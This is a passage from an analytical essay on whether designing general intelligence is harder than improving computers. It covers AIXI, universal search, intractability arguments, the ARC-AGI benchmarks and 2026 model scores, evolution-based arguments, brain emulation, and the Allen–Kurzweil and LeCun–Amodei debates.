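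### A specification that nobody can afford

If the world has patterns, the next thing to settle is which ones a general intelligence should expect. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave an answer in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π).

The sum covers every reward-giving environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The measure thus assumes that short descriptions are more likely to be true, a question the no-free-lunch theorems leave open.

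Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. If it has seen 0101010, a 12-bit program that repeats "01" forever has 256 times the weight of a 20-bit program that prints those seven digits and then only ones. AIXI works out what reward each program predicts for every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. A programmer doesn't need to give AIXI a task environment, because it tries out all possible formulations of its problem at once.

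Nobody can run AIXI, because doing so would require determining which programs eventually produce an output. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve in every case. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps, but every decision takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. A limit of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of text, multiplies the work by about 10³⁰¹. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an approximation that needs far less computation, and it learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and part of Pac-Man.

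The measure faces other objections besides the amount of computation it requires. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language AIXI might never explore, because it starts out assigning a very high probability to disaster after any unusual action. The definition also assumes that something outside the system supplies a numerical reward. Nobody gives the temporary worker such a number when she answers a customer's letter well, so a designer who wanted to replace her would still have to specify what makes a reply good.

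Leonid Levin's universal search (1973) applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of *l* bits 2^(−*l*) of the time, and checks everything they print until an answer passes. If some program of *l* bits finds the answer in *t* steps, universal search finds it in about 2^*l* × *t* steps, plus the checking. This holds for any such problem, even if no person has ever thought of the program. The factor 2^*l* does not grow with the size of the problem, so computer scientists call the method optimal up to a constant, but the constant is enormous. If the fastest program is 30 bits long and takes one second, universal search takes up to 34 years. If the program is 40 bits long, the length of five characters of text, the search takes about 35,000 years.

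General problem-solving has a specification, and with unlimited compute it would have something close to a solution. Much of the difficulty is in doing it with limited compute, so it looks more like optimisation than it first seems. Chess is an example. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1950 that a machine could in principle play perfectly by examining every continuation, but that at a million continuations a second its first move would take 10⁹⁰ years. Later programs examined a tiny fraction of the positions and judged them roughly, and in 1997 one of them beat the world champion.

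The resemblance is limited because the engineers who made a matrix multiplication 50,000 times faster began with a slow program that worked, and could compare every new version with it. Nobody has a slow AIXI to compare with, and nobody can calculate what AIXI would do in an office. Any version that can run in practice will also be much worse than AIXI in most environments, so its designers have to choose in which environments it may fail. A chess programmer can tell from the results of games whether a shortcut was worth taking, but designers of general intelligence would have to decide what to test before they could measure their progress.

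### Is learning from people intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues, argues that engineers could not obtain a tractable method for general problem-solving by training on human behaviour. Computer scientists call a method tractable if the time it takes grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, whereas one that takes 2^*n* steps needs more than 10³⁰.

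Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions. She can get as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves as a person might, but it only has to succeed noticeably more often than random guessing.

1. Making human-like AI from real data is at least as hard as this simplified task.
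2. A tractable method for the simplified task would also solve a mathematical one. In the mathematical task, somebody guarantees that either a short program predicts every example from some source, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and one has to find out which is the case.
3. The mathematical task is NP-hard. This means that a tractable method for it would yield tractable methods for every problem whose answers are easy to check, including the hardest puzzles of timetabling and packing.
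4. There are no tractable methods for NP-hard problems, even with the help of random choices.

The engineer can therefore succeed only on small cases. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the systems that companies build in the coming decades will be "decoys", which resemble human thinking without capturing it.

The fourth premise is unproven, but nearly all specialists believe it. The third rests on a theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. To justify the second, one runs the learning method on the examples and tests the program it returns on fresh ones. If that program beats chance, a short program that predicts everything must exist, because the guarantee rules out anything between perfect prediction and chance.

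Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. To solve the mathematical task, the learning method has to work on any source of examples the task supplies, including sources constructed to be as hard as possible. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the constructed cases. If human behaviour is easier, her method might fail on the mathematical task and still succeed with people, so the second premise fails. Requiring her method to work on every source would save that premise, but then her task would no longer be a simplification of the real one, and the first premise would fail.

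Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is NP-hard, yet in 2006 a group of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which distributions qualify, and it would have to account for the inductive biases of actual learning systems, meaning the patterns they favour before seeing any data.

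Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases, but van Rooij and colleagues claimed a proof of impossibility, so they need to show that it isn't one. Today's language models predict the next word a person wrote far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the situation, but it suggests that human data contain patterns that a practical method can find. The argument is also about behaving like a person, and a machine might solve the problems people solve without behaving like them. The argument still supports a computational counterpart to no free lunch, which is that no tractable method can learn every learnable source of data.

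### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, put efficiency into the definition itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is not a sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy as much skill as she wants with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical detail, the measure is an average over many tasks of

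(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

If two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a card game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. AIXI has unlimited compute and Chollet's basic formula ignores compute, so the main difference between the two definitions is that Legg and Hutter measure the reward an agent collects, while Chollet measures how much built-in knowledge and experience it needed to reach its level of skill.

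Chollet also published a test, ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in holes, for example. The tasks use only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people acquire early in life, such as counting and the idea of an object. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) call generalising to novel tasks "the essence of intelligence" and contrast it with skill one can prepare in advance. Their competition raised the best score on the private tasks from 33 to 55.5 per cent within a year, still well below the target of 85.

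ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score of any model that May was 3.0 per cent, and it treats scores under 5 per cent as noise. The OpenAI model that got this score had scored 53 per cent on the old test. By the end of the year, the winning competition entry had reached 24 per cent on the new test, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

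The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists instead of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The player therefore has to formulate the problem, which people did for GPS. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored almost nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general test of its kind that AI had not yet saturated, but that was no longer true six months later.

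| Date | Model and developer | Test | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, OpenAI | ARC-AGI-2 | Unpublished tasks | 3.0 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize's test | 90.4 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 0.37 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 7.8 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 30.2 |
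| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's own run and settings | 38.3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard | 62.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The scores on the third test are not percentages of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is the number of actions a human took divided by the number the model took, squared and capped at 100 per cent. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. A score near zero may therefore come from a model that solved some levels but used far more actions than a person, and part of the later rise may come from models using fewer actions. Scores had not yet risen in the first weeks, when the newest models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent,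 according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### How much the test conditions matter

A model plays these games through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter harness than with the Standard one, with no change to its weights.

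OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's own run of GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8. That is nearly five times as high, rather than the three times in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He has good reason for the distinction. The Decoder reports that when ARC Prize tried out a hand-made harness with researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness was made for and zero on an unfamiliar one.

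Press reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent its predecessor scored in the Standard harness. TNW made this mistake too, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent as the fair comparison. Even that is an eightfold rise within a few months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard to beat than the second-best of ten first-time players, which was the standard The Decoder described at the launch. Even so, the foundation acknowledges that it was wrong to expect models to need much more exploration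 than people do. Once a model has worked out how a game operates, it plays with about as few actions as a person.

Astra was much less economical with money. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or at least $139 per game, since it used only part of the 135-game collection. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

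A more basic limitation is that the score counts only actions inside the game, while Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and all of a system's experience. Before its first game, Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also start with knowledge and abilities from their own lives and from evolution, but no one has found a way to measure these and Astra's training on the same scale. A system could therefore match people in the games while learning much less efficiently overall.

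That training may also have included material aimed at this type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and could have trained it on similar games without seeing the real ones. The article cites a private test of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over the previous Opus model. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. This is one small test of one model, and ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning, though both explanations could be partly right. Nobody has published a comparable check on Astra.

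The records of Astra's games show it doing some of the work that people once did for GPS. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, listing the objects and their positions, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it faced a maze with guards. It began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

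ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system has it. The games have a narrow format, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal, which the player has to discover. The foundation is now working out how to test open-ended innovation, where examiners will have no winning position to check answers against.

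## Whether designing intelligence is the harder task

People can disagree about which task is harder because they measure difficulty differently, some by the number of researchers needed and others by the number of years. Large projects usually need many of both, so the difference often doesn't matter. But building a mind might take few people and an enormous amount of computation, or it might take decades because someone has to come up with a single missing idea, and a forecaster would have to treat these cases differently.

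### Five measures of difficulty

One measure of a task's difficulty is research labour, the number of person-years that go into it. By this measure chips have become harder to improve, since doubling their density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A second measure is the compute spent trying out candidate designs. A third is elapsed time, which includes waiting that extra staff cannot shorten, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory.

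Another measure of difficulty is the number of discoveries that must come in sequence. Suppose a project needs ten discoveries, and each takes ten people four years, for a total of 400 person-years. If the discoveries don't depend on each other, ten teams can finish in four years. If each builds on the one before, the project takes forty years, even with more teams.

The last measure is how easily the result can be checked, and by this measure designing intelligence is clearly the harder task. Twenty rounds of simple arithmetic will expose nearly every wrong matrix product. Nobody has a comparable check for general intelligence, and ARC Prize has needed three versions of its test since 2019 because models kept learning to score well on the old ones.

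One task can take less labour than another but more computing. Designing a leading processor takes thousands of engineers several years, whereas a small team might be able to write an evolutionary program to rerun the evolution of animal brains. Such a program copies its candidates with random changes, keeps those that do best, and repeats. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing it would need if it had to simulate as many nerve cells (neurons) as there were in natural evolution. They took 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, multiplied by ten to include all other animals, and got 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time.

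A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, and the most detailed models take about 10¹⁰. Models that treat many neurons as one unit might need a hundred or a thousand times fewer than the simple ones. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that rerunning evolution would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year. By their own inputs, the bottom of the range should be about 10³⁴, or some 3 × 10⁴¹ operations over the year. If the processor's designers keep 100,000 machines busy for three years testing their design, at 10¹² operations a second each, they use about 10²⁵ operations. Rerunning evolution is therefore harder by compute, by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, although designing the processor is harder by labour.

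### The argument by reduction

Computer scientists often compare problems by reduction. If a method for solving problem B would also solve problem A, then B is at least as hard as A. The same reasoning seems to settle whether designing human-level intelligence is harder than improving existing computers.

1. A system with full human-level general intelligence could do any intellectual work that people do.
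2. Improving computers is intellectual work that people do.
3. Anyone who built such a system would therefore also have the means to improve computers.
4. A better computer does not by itself give anyone an intelligence, just as a faster route-finder still only finds routes.

Designing the intelligence is then at least as hard as improving the computer, and probably harder.

The first premise depends on "human-level" meaning the level of the whole community that designs and makes chips, not of one person. Even a machine at that level could make only the improvements that people can make. Nobody knows how to build a human-level mind or a chip that runs close to Landauer's limit on energy. If "improving computers" includes tasks like building that chip, it may well be harder than building the mind.

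A more serious weakness is that the argument leaves out the cost of the work that the machine does after somebody has built it. Let *B* be the cost of building the intelligence, *R* the cost of running it until it has improved the computer, and *D* the least that the improvement can cost by any method. Building the intelligence and setting it to work is one such method, so

*D* ≤ *B* + *R*, and therefore *B* ≥ *D* − *R*.

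Suppose that doubling the density of chips again takes 50,000 person-years of human work, or 50,000 machine-years at the same price. Then *R* equals *D*, and the argument shows only that *B* is at least zero. Reductions in mathematics are informative because translating one problem into another takes little work, but here the translation consists of doing all the engineering. The argument is sound as a claim about abilities, since the ability to do everything people do includes the ability to improve computers, but it shows nothing useful about cost unless machine labour is much cheaper than human labour.

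Even where the argument works, it shows only that designing human-level intelligence is at least as hard as improving existing computers. The two tasks could be equally hard, or designing intelligence could take a thousand times the effort.

The fourth premise can also be challenged. Better computers may make a crude search for intelligence affordable, even though they are not themselves intelligent. In that case, improving computers would be most of the work of building a mind. Rerunning evolution is an extreme example. A hall of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips performs about 10²⁰ operations a second, and the least demanding rerun needs 10¹⁴ times as many, or between 46 and 47 doublings. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the cost of that hall would buy enough computing power in about 79 years.

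Computers would probably run into physical limits before then. At Landauer's minimum, with only one bit erased per operation, 10³⁴ operations a second would use about 30 trillion watts, more than humanity now draws from all sources.

However, engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acts on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, that mutations which have always been lethal keep recurring, and that selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the extra food and slow growth it requires. They say avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they have no good way to tell which. Falling prices would take about 23 years to close the remaining gap if the saving were ten orders of magnitude, while a phone would be powerful enough if it were 25. Whether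 better computers could produce a mind without much further thought therefore depends on the size of this saving, which is uncertain by a factor of 10²⁰.

### Evolution and the luck of observers

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence from nothing, and it had no understanding of what it was producing. Chalmers bases a short argument on this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
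2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. The reasoning behind the second premise is that people can plan and evolution can't, so people should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. He accepts that a critic might say evolution needed a history too complex to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck, so he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, but anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky will now deny the first instead.

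Evolution's success in producing human intelligence doesn't show that it needed little luck. Shulman and Bostrom explain why by describing two possible worlds. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligent beings. In the second, Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces any. In both worlds, everyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so that success is poor evidence of the odds.

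How much human existence alone shows depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone wakes in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

One approach, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if one were a random member of all the people who exist. After heads everybody is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only one person in a hundred is, so for someone in those rooms the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's existence is evidence for the hypothesis with more people in it. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that one is in the first ten rooms cancels this advantage exactly, which makes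 heads and tails equally likely.

The approaches give very different results when applied to evolution. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if we count ourselves among evolved intelligent beings, we are certain in either world to find that intelligence evolved on our planet, so finding this is not evidence for either world. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should end up thinking Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it contains so many more observers. They would still favor Non-hard Intelligence even if biologists had evidence against it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who starts out giving any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it, which many people would take as a reason to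 reject the assumption.

Those who reject it can still learn from abilities that evolved more than once, because our existence as observers doesn't guarantee that an ability evolved a second time. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

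Shulman's slides give three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. The hard step may instead come later, between the intelligence of a crow and that of a person. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been a rare design that happened to be easy to extend. If the second reading is right, machines might reach the level of a crow and then stop improving. If the third is right, the hard part for engineers would be finding the right basic design, and the rest would follow.

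Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been exceedingly hard to evolve, but is still consistent with its having been so. They take this as some support for the feasibility of human-level AI. But they also point out that, even if intelligence was easy to evolve, engineers will find it easy to design only if they are at least roughly as good at finding designs as evolution was. Showing that they are this good requires separate evidence, drawn from what engineers have managed to do.

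### Gradient descent as a blind designer

Most current models come from a search that understands no more than evolution does, but wastes much less. It is called gradient descent. For each weight in the model, a program works out how the error would change if the weight were slightly larger, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, the new value of a weight *w* is

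*w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the error as *w* changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the error is (*w* − 3)² and *w* starts at 0, the slope is −6, so with *η* = 0.1 the new value is 0.6. The next step gives 1.08, and after enough steps *w* settles close to 3, where the error is smallest.

Testing a model's billions of weights one at a time would take billions of trial runs for each training step. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, for all the weights at once, using only a few times the computation of one run. Natural selection provides far less information per trial, because an animal's death does not show which of its genes should have been different, or how.

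Training an AI by gradient descent probably takes vastly less computation than rerunning evolution would. Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest training runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Rerunning evolution would take at least several hundred trillion times as many. The comparison is imperfect because evolution produced minds that can do things Grok 4 can't. Language models also learn from text by people, whose brains evolution had already produced and whose knowledge took thousands of years to collect. Evolution had no such text to learn from, so part of the reduction in computation comes from copying what evolution and people had already produced.

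Gradient descent also makes the two tasks harder to tell apart. Reducing a model's error on a fixed collection of text is optimisation in the strict sense, because the job is defined and the result can be measured. Intelligence is not part of the objective, so any that appears is a by-product, as it was in evolution. Researchers who train models this way have replaced a task they cannot specify with one they can. Whether that is good enough depends on whether there is some measurable error that a system can make very small only by becoming generally intelligent.

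### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search by scanning a human brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections, then running a simulation that behaves as the brain would. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that reproduced a person's behaviour would count as AI. He thinks the evidence is against the objection that the brain is more than a machine, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

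Hardware may not be the main obstacle. A human brain has just under 10¹¹ neurons. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the computation needed to simulate one neuron, simulating a whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second if very simple models of neurons are good enough, and up to 10²¹ if the most detailed models are necessary. The lower figure is a tenth of what one H100 is rated at, and the higher would require about a million H100s, not counting the time needed to move data between them.

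Finding out what to simulate is much further off. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of a small roundworm in 1986, and one of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. A wiring diagram also omits, for example, how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience, so even the worm's diagram is not enough on its own to predict the animal's behavior.

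An emulation could meet the definition of human-level general intelligence without anyone designing a mind. Its makers would need better microscopes and a good account of single neurons, but they would not need to know how neurons together produce thought. For the same reason, Chalmers doubts that emulation alone would lead further. Once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. But he thinks emulated researchers on fast hardware might help find a method that people could extend.

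Emulation also shows that creating human-level intelligence is different from designing it, though the argument by reduction treats them as the same. An emulated chip engineer could improve chips as well as the original did, so its makers would have the means to improve computers. But they would have got it by copying the engineer, which would have been easier than designing an intelligence.

### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

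In October 2011 Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil disagreed about how much people must understand before they can build a mind. Kurzweil, an American inventor, had predicted that machines would far exceed human intelligence by about 2045. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to him in MIT Technology Review.

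Allen and Greaves did not dispute that hardware had improved quickly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument that human-level AI also needs software, which researchers can get in three ways: working out scientifically how the brain thinks, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Science advances irregularly, and they expected it to run into a "complexity brake", because each level of the brain that scientists come to understand reveals a more complicated one beneath it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They thought duplicating a brain would face the same problem, since a scan is useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.

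In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued that nobody needs to understand the brain, since scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. This is right about the brain as a whole, but people would still need to understand its parts, because a simulation has to contain some rule for what each neuron does.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week or so in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying and had cited only an essay from 2001. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the rest of his reply. Allen and Greaves had written that laws of progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that this is true of particular technologies, such as vacuum tubes, but that when one nears its limit, engineers look harder for the next, and the overall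 trend continues. He compared the trend to a gas, which is highly predictable as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

The comparison with a gas is weak. A gas is predictable because it contains a huge number of molecules that move almost independently, whereas research projects are few and researchers copy each other's work. Also, Kurzweil's smooth curves track the price and capacity of hardware, while Allen and Greaves were asking about software.

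His better argument is that the brain's design contains far less information than its number of connections suggests. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and if every circuit were unique, a full description would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the brain grows from the genome, which Kurzweil says contains only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design. The brain must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns, with most of the later detail coming from experience, which AI systems can also learn from.

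This limits how complicated the basic design can be, but a short design can still be very hard to find. AIXI can be written on one line, but nobody can run it. Ten million bytes are 80 million bits, so a blind search through programs of that length would have 2 to the power of 80 million candidates. A genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry supplies much of what the instructions leave out. Kurzweil's figure shows that researchers don't need to discover 100 trillion separate facts, but it doesn't indicate how long they will take to discover the ones they need.

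AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves don't measure how fast brain science or AI is moving, so their article can't show whether progress will be too slow for a given date. Their assessment of creating AI from scratch looks weaker now than when they wrote it. They expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too, but models have since learned to write programs and play unfamiliar games, even though their developers still understand little about human thought. The dispute over 2045 remains unsettled because that year is still 19 years away.

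The complexity brake also distinguishes the two tasks less than Allen and Greaves supposed. Chip designers face a very similar slowdown and have kept up the pace by adding researchers. If AI can do the same, the brake makes intelligence more expensive to design but not a different kind of problem. However, extra researchers could not make up for the slowdown if progress depended on discoveries that have to come one after another.

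### Is there an idea missing?

Yann LeCun believes that at least one major discovery is still to come. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping develop the methods behind present AI, led AI research at Meta for over a decade, and left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop "world models". These systems learn from cameras and other sensors to predict what is likely to happen next, including as a result of their own actions, and use those predictions to choose what to do.

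LeCun's argument starts from the fact that language models predict the next word. He thinks this works well for mathematics and programming, where sequences are fairly predictable, and badly for most of the physical world. In a speech in Seoul on 12 October 2026, reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions. He concluded that machines have turned out to handle language easily but not reality. He also says that language models lack a lasting memory of what happens to them, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. They work within a limited stretch of text and don't learn from new experience.

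LeCun has stated this conclusion more strongly at some times than at others. The News International quotes him as saying that the success of language models at writing code is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". According to Observer, he conceded at a conference in June that better language models could be one path but "kind of a slow way". The first statement implies that human-level intelligence requires a discovery that is still missing. The second implies that present methods might eventually reach it, but that his own approach would be faster.

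Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took nearly the opposite position in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said he still held his "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017. It holds that progress depends on a few ingredients, chiefly the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement as the model grows, and that clever new techniques matter little. Part of his evidence is scaling laws, the regular curves along which models' errors have fallen as developers added compute. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at about 90 per cent. LeCun told his audience in June not to expect that country next year, which doesn't contradict Amodei's ten-year forecast.

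In response to comparisons like the one with the teenager, Amodei suggested that training a model corresponds to something between the evolution of the human brain and the learning a person does in life. A teenager starts driving lessons with a brain that evolution has shaped and sixteen years of experience watching things move, so on this view it would be unfair to compare a model's whole training with a few hours in a car. This helps to explain why models need so much data, but it leaves open whether they can learn a new physical skill as quickly as a teenager after training.

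The results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the stronger version of LeCun's claim. In the maze with guards, GPT-6 Astra predicted the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. That is a form of planning from predicted consequences, which LeCun says language models lack. But the games take place on small grids where each move always has the same effect, so they are the kind of predictable problem he expects such models to solve well. Astra's highest score also depended partly on software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Someone who agrees with LeCun could say that engineers added this memory because the model had none of its own.

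Both sides could probably fit a good deal of further evidence to their views, because they disagree about what counts as a new idea. Models have changed in more than size since 2020. For example, developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length before they reply. Amodei can call this the same recipe with a better objective, while a critic can call it a new discovery that the recipe needed. A clearer test would be whether a robot could learn an unfamiliar household job from an hour's demonstration, in a house it had never seen. If a scaled-up version of present models could do this, LeCun's main example would no longer support his case.

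A machine that failed that test could still have general intelligence, at least if intelligence means the capacity to solve intellectual problems. Plenty of people can't drive, and nobody thinks they lack general intelligence. LeCun's examples matter most if people also use their ability to predict the physical world to plan a project or notice that a plan has gone wrong. He thinks they do, but a machine might do those things in another way.

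If Amodei is right, most of the remaining work is adding more of the known ingredients, so designing intelligence is now much like improving computers, except that the result is harder to check. If LeCun is right, designing intelligence needs at least one discovery that more money can't reliably speed up. But even he accepts that language models are very good at programming, which is much of the work of speeding up existing computers. In that case, machines could become expert at improving computers well before anyone builds one that can think about as wide a range of things as a person.

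## How computing power and algorithms depend on each other

Amodei's belief in compute has predecessors. Between 1985 and 1999 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec each argued that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI. Shulman and Sandberg put their arguments into a common form:

1. Hardware will go on improving exponentially, so that within several decades people can cheaply buy more processing power than a human brain has.
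2. If that much processing power were cheap, researchers would probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

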